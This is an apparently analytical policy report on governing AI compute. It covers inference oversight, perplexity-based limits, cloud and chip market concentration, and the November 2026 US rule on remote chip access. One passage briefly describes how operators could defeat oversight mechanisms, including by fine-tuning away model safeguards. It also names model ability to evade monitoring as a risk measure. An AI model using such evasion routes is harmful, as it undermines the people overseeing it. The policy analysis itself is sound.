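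Extra inference compute does not always help, because repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason and many problems have no quick way to check an answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it well. It also notes that a threshold that included inference would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. The same weights could therefore exceed the threshold for one customer but not for another.

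Overseers can look for inference scaling because it is expensive. A customer who spends millions of dollars on inference for one project will stand out in a cloud operator's or API provider's billing records. Overseers would learn of the project only after the model was trained, but perhaps still before any harm occurred.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a model further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. It can greatly improve a model's reasoning or coding without another large run of pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. A threshold on total training compute would include this extra training, but a threshold on pretraining compute alone would miss it. A cloud operator might also find reinforcement learning harder to recognize as training, because generating the attempts is inference, the same process a model uses to answer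 users.

**Reusing an existing model** can take much less compute than training the original. Ansari's April review notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with additional data, typically uses less than 1% of the compute of pretraining. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning it would typically take less than 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold. Distillation can also produce a comparable model with much less compute. Whether these models exceed a threshold depends on whether the law counts only the new compute or also includes the compute used for the original model.

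### Oversight while a model runs

If more of a model's ability comes from how people run it, regulators could place more duties on API providers. Ansari's *Beyond Training* reviewed 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference and found that 15 have commercial foundations already in use.

That is a better record than many of the proposed chip controls have, but "in use" means only that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology commercially. The technology may still not be good enough for a regulator to rely on. The evidence came from four companies. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five, and was one grade more pessimistic about the other two.

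Ansari then asked who might try to defeat each mechanism. The ratings hold when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A dishonest operator could misreport which model it was running or tamper with the system meant to prove it. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from the model, although checks on the surrounding platform, such as account limits, can survive.

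Inference-stage oversight is best suited to ordinary customers of law-abiding companies. A government worried about what a rival state will do with AI has to act earlier, before that state has the chips or the model weights.

Monitoring each inference query also affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does, as Ansari notes.

### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure it during training, and it is closer to capability than compute is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards.

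A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so better predictions lower both. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to current methods of monitoring models' written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on November 30 that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman,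 backed the general idea of limits with safeguards before each step.

Perplexity is attractive because it captures improvements in algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, a compute threshold becomes less strict but a perplexity limit does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who made this point when praising the proposal.

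Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

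Kaplan's figures show how large the first problem is. AECI is the index of overall capability that Kaplan used:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, yet it scores 12 points lower on the capability index. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 on the index, up from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at almost the same loss.

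Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to use the same test text. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves.

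Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). If the same were true under a limit, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to the leading closed models. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would also put more effort into other methods, so the delay could be shorter.

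The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to add overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But all of these depend on the developer's internal information. A cloud operator can count chip-hours without the developer's help but cannot see the loss of a model in training, so a government would need access to the developer's records to enforce a perplexity limit.

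## How many companies would have to be regulated at each layer?

A perplexity limit would apply to perhaps a dozen developers, while a rule on everyone who rents out AI chips would apply to more than 200 companies. But the number of companies in a market is a poor guide to how hard it is to regulate. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 AI processor companies, but one of them has 95% of the market, so regulating the other 107 would cover only another 5%.

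Knowing what share of the activity the largest few companies handle, and how easily others can start supplying the rest, is more useful than counting companies.

### Chip designers and their buyers

Peddie's 95% presumably covers only chips that companies sell to others. It cannot describe all AI computing power, because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, mainly for its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, which would therefore provide nearly a fifth of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

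Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. A government could also cover most of the advanced chips by regulating their main manufacturer, TSMC, but it would miss some, such as the inference chip that Samsung will reportedly make for Anthropic.

A rule that left out Huawei could cover nearly all the world's AI chips and still miss the main supplier to China, the country that American export controls target. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

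Chip buyers are less concentrated than chip designers. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI used to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can easily check those few customers, but the other half of the revenue comes from many smaller buyers, and a shell company is much easier to hide among them.

### Large clouds and new rivals

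Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a rule that applied only to companies renting out chips would not cover it.

Meanwhile, the number of smaller operators is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out GPUs, up from 124 in October 2024 and 169 in March 2025. Many are "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in AI chips. According to report co-authors Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), the 84 companies that received a rating make up 95% of the market by volume, which leaves 5% for the other 125.

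Neoclouds' revenue was more than $25 billion in 2025, and in the last quarter it was 223% higher than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). They are still small beside Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have 67% of the public cloud market according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), though this includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

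A company with enough chips can enter the cloud market quickly. SpaceX used its data centers for its own AI models before it began renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. By the third quarter of 2026, it was one of the world's ten largest cloud infrastructure companies, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic also entered the top ten, although it rents most of its chips from others. The ranking presumably counts access to Claude as a cloud service, which is another reason to define operators by what they do.

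Operators also rent chips from each other. Microsoft, for example, rents some from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Only Microsoft knows the final customer, so a rule has to specify which operator must check that customer's identity.

### When five companies cover 80%

Suppose that a country has 1 million AI chips for rent. Five large operators have 800,000 of them, and fifty small operators share the rest:

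| Operators | Chips each | Total chips | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 large | 160,000 | 800,000 | 80% |
| 10 medium | 12,000 | 120,000 | 12% |
| 40 small | 2,000 | 80,000 | 8% |

A government that regulates only the five large operators will learn about most AI activity. This may be enough if it wants statistics, or if the customers it cares about are well-known developers that need more chips than a small operator has.

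Regulating only the large operators would not stop someone determined to avoid the rule, because that person needs only one of the other fifty operators to accept them. If each of the fifty has a 5% chance of accepting a customer whom the large operators have refused, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

Someone who wants to run a finished model could realistically use any of the fifty operators, because it may take only a few dozen chips. But a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 H100s, and only the ten medium operators have that many. The chance that at least one of the ten accepts the run is 40%.

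If the government extended the rule to those ten, it would regulate 15 companies with 92% of capacity. No unregulated operator could then host the run in a month, even though the regulated share would have risen only from 80%. The customer would have to combine chips from at least five small operators, or use one of them for almost five months. The government should therefore set the cutoff at the size of the smallest operator that could do the job it is worried about, which can't be determined from market share.

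Heim and colleagues make a related argument about customers who split a training run across operators. They assume a threshold slightly above the compute used for existing models, and a next generation that needs about ten times as much. To keep each piece below the threshold, a customer would need more than ten operators, each with a great deal of capacity, and would struggle to find them without being noticed. This protection is weaker for smaller increases in compute, since a run of twice the threshold would need only three operators.

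### Developers above the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that developers probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. They came from only 12 developers. The last column shows which of these have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

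| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Signed the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | 2 | Yes |
| xAI | 2 | Safety and security chapter only |
| Inflection, Meta, Z.AI | 2 each | No |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each | No |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models, or 58%. The count is uncertain because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimated some of the figures from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belong in the count.

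Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The number of companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, since each developer tends to train several. At the mid-2025 ratio of models to developers, 30 models would come from about 11 developers. A threshold that rose with the size of the largest training runs would also limit the number of regulated companies. Epoch AI projected that only 11 new models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, although its scenarios ranged from 3 to 56.

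Counting the signatories of the EU code is a poor way to count the developers that matter. The Commission lists 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter, while Kroet (2025) reported 26 at the start. Only four of the 21 appear in Epoch AI's list. Most of the others don't need the safety and security chapter, which the Commission says is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Meta and all three Chinese developers in the table are missing from the Commission's list, but the AI Act still applies to them in the EU because the code is only a voluntary way of showing compliance.

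### Sellers of model access and their customers

The developer of a closed model such as Claude decides who can sell access to it, so a regulator can ask the developer for a list of authorized sellers. The list will not include unauthorized resellers.

Open-weight models have no fixed list of providers. The hyperscalers host them alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but anyone who rents enough chips can offer the same open-weight models without having to train one. A regulator could cover the most popular services and still leave customers many alternatives.

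Customers are far too numerous to regulate one by one. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government can still single out the largest customers, but they are not necessarily the most dangerous.

At the cloud layer, frontier developers are also only some of the large customers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the roughly 20 million in the world. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Companies use some of the rest to choose which advertisements and social media posts to show people. A cloud operator looking for an unknown developer would have to sort through these other uses too.

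### Where the cloud chips are

A government also needs some of these companies within its territory if it wants to inspect their data centers. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centers in one area, of six large public clouds in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. GPUs were available in 101 of those regions, spread across 30 countries and territories.

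The researchers then grouped countries by the best Nvidia chips available in each. The A100, from 2020, and the newer H100 are well suited to training. The V100, from 2017, is often too slow for training large models but can still run trained ones.

| Group | Number | Best chips available | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17 | A100 or H100 | United States, China, Japan, Britain, India |
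| Compute South | 13 | V100 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Norway, Poland, the United Arab Emirates |

China had 27 cloud regions with GPUs, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. But eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. South Africa was the only African country where any of the six companies had a cloud region.

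These differences affect what a government could do. A country in the Compute North could require an audit of a developer's data before the developer starts training a model in that country's data centers. A country in the Compute South could control which models run locally but would have less influence over how developers make them. A country in the Compute Desert would have no public cloud chips to regulate.

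The census is three years old, and it recorded which chips a region offered but not how many. It also left out TPUs, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland, for instance, counts as part of the Compute Desert although it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Lehdonvirta and colleagues were unsure whether the gaps would close as newer chips spread, or persist because operators save money by concentrating them. Synergy's figures slightly support the second possibility, because the American share of the whole cloud market rose in the first two quarters of 2026.

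### Developers that supply themselves

A developer that owns its data centers has no outside operator to report on it. This already applies to much of the frontier:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Google, Amazon |
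| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The last column is simplified, since Meta also rents some chips. Epoch AI gives wide ranges for the totals. By its central estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for 52% of the computing power in the table, so the operator and the developer belong to the same company for about half of this frontier computing.

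Heim and colleagues include these companies in their definition of an operator, but they warn that developers that supply their own compute and close financial partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, have strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protection and, in the longer term, licenses for operators. Financial regulators face a similar problem with corporations that run their own banks.

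Another check is to compare a company's reports with its suppliers' records. Even Google relies on Broadcom to supply its TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates their number mainly from Broadcom's revenue. A regulator with access to Broadcom's delivery records could tell whether Google had left a large cluster out of its report, but not what Google was doing with the chips.

### Rules built for giants

Compliance costs can make a concentrated market even more concentrated. Suppose identity checks, record keeping and audits cost every operator $5 million a year. That would be 10% of revenue for a neocloud that earns $50 million a year, but only about 0.003% of Amazon's annualized cloud revenue, based on the roughly $40 billion it earned in the second quarter of 2026.

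Heim and colleagues warn that such duties could keep smaller companies out and strengthen the hyperscalers. They expect the effect to be limited if the rules apply only to operators that can support frontier AI and to customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The American proposal to make cloud operators verify all foreign customers was much broader, and a presidential advisory committee criticized it partly for harming American operators' competitiveness. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a standards agency could support free, open-source compliance tools, which would reduce the fixed cost for everyone.

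Exempting small companies would protect competition but recreate the gap in the example, where one willing operator is enough. A better exemption would depend on the size of the job. An operator of any size could rent out a few hundred chips with only basic checks, but would have to verify a customer who wanted 10,000. Small operators would rarely have to do this more expensive verification, since most don't have 10,000 chips to rent. This would work for large training runs but not for inference, where a dangerous job may be no bigger than thousands of harmless ones.

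Antitrust law can also help oversight. Heim and colleagues suggest using it to limit the partnerships between cloud operators and developers that create the strongest incentives to collude. Regulators would then have more companies to oversee, but cloud operators would have less reason to protect the developers they serve.

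## How far do one country's chip and cloud rules reach abroad?

A government can inspect data centers in its territory and give orders to companies based there. The United States also claims authority over certain goods wherever they are, including AI chips that have never entered the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, an AI chip can remain subject to American law when one Malaysian company sells it to another. Since November 19, 2026, the regulations have also limited which cloud customers such chips can serve.

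### How American law follows a chip

The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without being moved.

These rules apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". Goods in the United States qualify, and so do American-made goods anywhere. A product made abroad can qualify under either of two tests.

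Under the **de minimis rule**, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Cuba and Iran. Suppose a chip made in Taiwan sells for $30,000 and contains $1,500 of controlled American parts. The American share is 5%, so the chip is not subject to the EAR under this rule. If Nvidia designed the chip in the United States, that work would not raise the share, because for hardware the test counts only physical parts and any software supplied with them.

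The **foreign direct product rule** covers foreign-made products that come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a factory whose major equipment comes directly from such technology or software. Versions of the rule differ in which products, destinations and buyers they cover.

The United States used its foreign-produced direct product rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to some chipmaking equipment.

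An Nvidia chip made by TSMC easily meets the test, since Nvidia designs it with American technology and TSMC makes it with American equipment. The version of the test for advanced computing chips applies to every destination, and the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

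### One chip in Malaysia

A chip that is subject to the EAR does not always need a license. That depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The table follows an H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a Malaysian-owned data center buys:

| Event | Legal term | Did BIS require a license before November 19, 2026? | Does it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip goes from Taiwan to the Malaysian data center | Reexport | No | Yes |
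| The data center sells it to another Malaysian company | In-country transfer | No | Yes |
| The data center sells it to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | In-country transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Someone sends it to China | Reexport | Yes | Yes |
| The data center starts renting it to a Chinese company, along with many others | In-country transfer, because the end use has changed | No | Yes, above a threshold |

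The second-to-last column describes what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced. On paper, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including its control on exporting certain model weights.

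That gap in enforcement also caused confusion about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce the license requirement for companies headquartered in China even when they were located elsewhere. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. A Chinese company in Malaysia that could not buy the chips without a license could still rent them from a neighboring data center.

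### Why renting was outside the rules

BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud customer sends data and gets results, while the chip stays where it is. BIS reasoned similarly that a foreigner who used a program on an American server did not receive an export, as long as they could not download the program or get its code. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable order relied on much the same distinction between using a model and receiving its weights.

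The distinction works well for products that are of little use over the internet, such as missile guidance systems. It works less well for chips, because an AI developer wants the results of a chip's calculations and can get them just as well from a rented chip.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule to regulate cloud access more directly. It would have required American cloud operators to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Operators would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

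The proposal relied on emergency economic powers, and its reach depended on the operator's nationality. It would therefore not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips, even though the chips were subject to the EAR.

The department had not issued a final version when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training. The instruction to verify customers came from an order Trump had signed at the end of his first term, so the revocation did not remove it.

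The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips, as it already controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The department could then regulate chip rentals directly, without having to show that a chip had moved or that its use had changed.

### The November 2026 rule

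The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead used its existing powers to issue *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, 2026, before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if all of the following are true:

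- The company knows that the chips will go into a data center that will provide computing power to certain customers.
- Those customers have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent company there.
- The data center will give them access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed.

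The arms embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS will consider license applications case by case, so the rule does not completely ban renting to Chinese companies.

Legally, the rule controls the chip's end use. News reports, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), have described it as treating remote access as an export, which is a fair summary of its effect. Someone who ships a chip to a data center needs a license because of whom the data center will serve. If the data center later takes on a Chinese customer, the change counts as an in-country transfer, and the data center's owner or operator needs the license, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

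The rule applies only when a chip moves abroad or changes use there (an "in-country transfer"), so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company, and the House bill probably would too. The government can at least inspect American data centers more easily than foreign ones, and it has other legal powers over their owners.

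A seller who knows about a prohibited end use cannot rely on the de minimis rule, however small the American share of a foreign product is. Morrison Foerster describes section 744.24 as a "see-through" provision because it still covers American-origin items when they are part of a foreign product.

### Who counts as a Chinese customer?

| Customer of a Malaysian data center | Covered, above the threshold? |
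|---|---|
| A company based in Shenzhen | Yes |
| Its subsidiary in Singapore | Yes, because of the parent company |
| A Malaysian reseller that passes the computing power on to the Shenzhen company | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| A Singapore company with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent | Not under the headquarters test |

The headquarters test is much wider than a check of billing addresses, but it is harder to apply because shell companies in two or three countries can stand between the company named on the contract and its ultimate parent. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control. This amounts to a know-your-customer duty for companies at both the cloud and chip layers.

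How closely a company must check its customers depends partly on what counts as knowledge under the EAR. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller who hears that a new Malaysian operator has a single large customer in Shenzhen can't protect itself by leaving the customer's name out of the paperwork. A seller who asks sensible questions and is told a convincing lie is in a much better legal position, even though the chips would serve the same customer.

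This partly counters the incentive Grunewald and Fist described for sellers to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. But at the time of the sale, the seller needs to know only what the chips will be used for. After that, the duty falls mainly on the operator.

One exemption, for commercial recommender systems, depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which operators normally cannot see. These systems choose things like products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, and BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

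A Chinese company such as ByteDance needs many chips for recommendations and also trains large language models. From the outside, training a recommender looks a lot like other training, and the classifiers that researchers have tested were not designed to distinguish them. An operator would probably have to rely on the customer to declare what it is training, perhaps with support from an audit or confidential computing.

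### How much computing does the threshold allow?

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. BIS introduced the measure in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
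- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760
- Combined speed at 40% utilization: 760 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- Total in a year of 31.5 million seconds: about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A customer who stayed just below the American limit for a year would also stay just below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. But the American rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, while the EU counts the total computing that went into a model, however long it took. A customer with 760 chips could therefore pass the EU threshold after about 13 months without ever exceeding the American limit.

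The result also depends on how many bits each number uses. Many developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The chip's TPP stays the same because the speed doubles while the number of bits halves. But at the same utilization, the customer could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in a year.

Faster chips reduce the number that a customer can rent, but not their combined speed:

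| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 330 |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 2,300 times as much computing power as the limit allows, so a Chinese company could not compete at the frontier with one cluster just below the limit.

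DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 760 chips, the same job would take about 153 days. V3 is old by now, and the figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, but the comparison shows that the rule permits more than small academic projects.

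The threshold also covers inference, since BIS justifies the rule by the danger of both training and running advanced models. If one copy of a large model needs 32 chips, 760 chips could run 23 copies. That would be plenty for a company's own researchers or a small group of hackers, but too few to serve the users of a popular chatbot.

### Linked data centers

An operator might try to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, so Section 744.24 adds up the computing power of linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as a single system. Three linked sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would have a combined TPP of 19 million. If the sites were not linked, each would have a TPP of 6.3 million and none would need a license.

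Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether BIS would count them together and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Separating it could make compliance easier to check or simply keep each site below the limit, depending on how the operator did it.

The rule also leaves unclear how to count several customers at one site. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data center. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, but each has only 1.58 million. The rule's summary refers to data centers that supply "companies" in the listed countries, while its explanation of the new control refers to access for "an entity". Morrison Foerster describes the total in terms of companies, and Wiley Rein in terms of an entity. The law should make this clear, because a data center with many small Chinese customers may need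 a license under only one of these readings.

A Chinese developer could also rent chips from several unrelated operators. Ten data centers with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about 39 days. Training one model across them would require frequent communication between the sites, which might make them "linked" or at least attract attention. Inference is easier to divide, because each site can answer requests without the others. Detecting rentals split this way would require shared records like those Seferis and Fist propose.

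### What happens to existing customers?

A data center that was already providing this much computing to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day allowance covers qualifying chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect. AIAIAI.FYI lists that allowance as ending on December 21.

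Unusually, BIS threatened the data center's future supply rather than saying that continuing the service would itself break the law. This was probably because the chips had already arrived and their use had not changed, so there was no new export, reexport or transfer for the rule to prohibit.

Control over future chip supply gives the United States strong leverage over some operators. A Malaysian company that gets a tenth of its revenue from Chinese customers and plans to triple its stock of Nvidia chips would almost certainly give up those customers if it could not get a license. An operator that serves only Chinese companies and already has all the chips it needs might keep serving them for the several years its chips remain useful. The United States might also be more worried about the second operator.

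### The five added countries

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted, and the Commerce secretary can add other countries. The requirement is simpler to enforce than section 744.24 because it does not depend on what the seller knows about the data center's customers. It also lets BIS examine buyers, including shell companies like the one in the Malaysian smuggling case, before they receive any chips.

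Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to the five-country license, so an American-owned data center in Malaysia would still need a license under section 744.24 to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

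Local companies in these five countries are therefore at a disadvantage. A Malaysian operator has to wait for a license, while Microsoft can bring the same chips to a nearby site without one. The different treatment has a security reason, since the United States can supervise Microsoft more easily. But it also encourages host countries to depend on data centers over which the United States can claim authority through both the chips and the operator's nationality. Three of the five countries (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) were already short of good public cloud chips in the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

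Host governments still have reasons to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put companies or individuals on the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American goods. Malaysia began helping before the rule. In July 2025 it required permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, which gave its customs officers a legal reason to stop them.

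Without such help, American officials can do little to check what is happening in a foreign data center. BIS has few enforcement staff overseas. It can demand documents from a Malaysian operator and threaten to cut off the operator's chip supply, but it can't search the building without Malaysia's permission.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal basis for the rule is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act lets the bureau (BIS) regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction. BIS can also identify end uses that threaten national security and restrict the movement of controlled items to them. Remote access is not among the listed activities.

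BIS has a good argument for requiring licenses for new chips. If it can require a license for a chip that will help design a missile, it can presumably require one for a chip that will train models for a Chinese company, because the chip physically crosses a border in both cases. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing requirement for chips sold to those companies.

Its argument is weaker when an already installed chip only gets a new cloud customer. The operator could reply that it is still the end user and is still using the chip for the same purpose, running a data center, and could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position considerably but does not completely overturn it. If ordinary cloud service remains outside the EAR, BIS has to explain why the same service becomes a controlled end use at 12,000,000 TPP.

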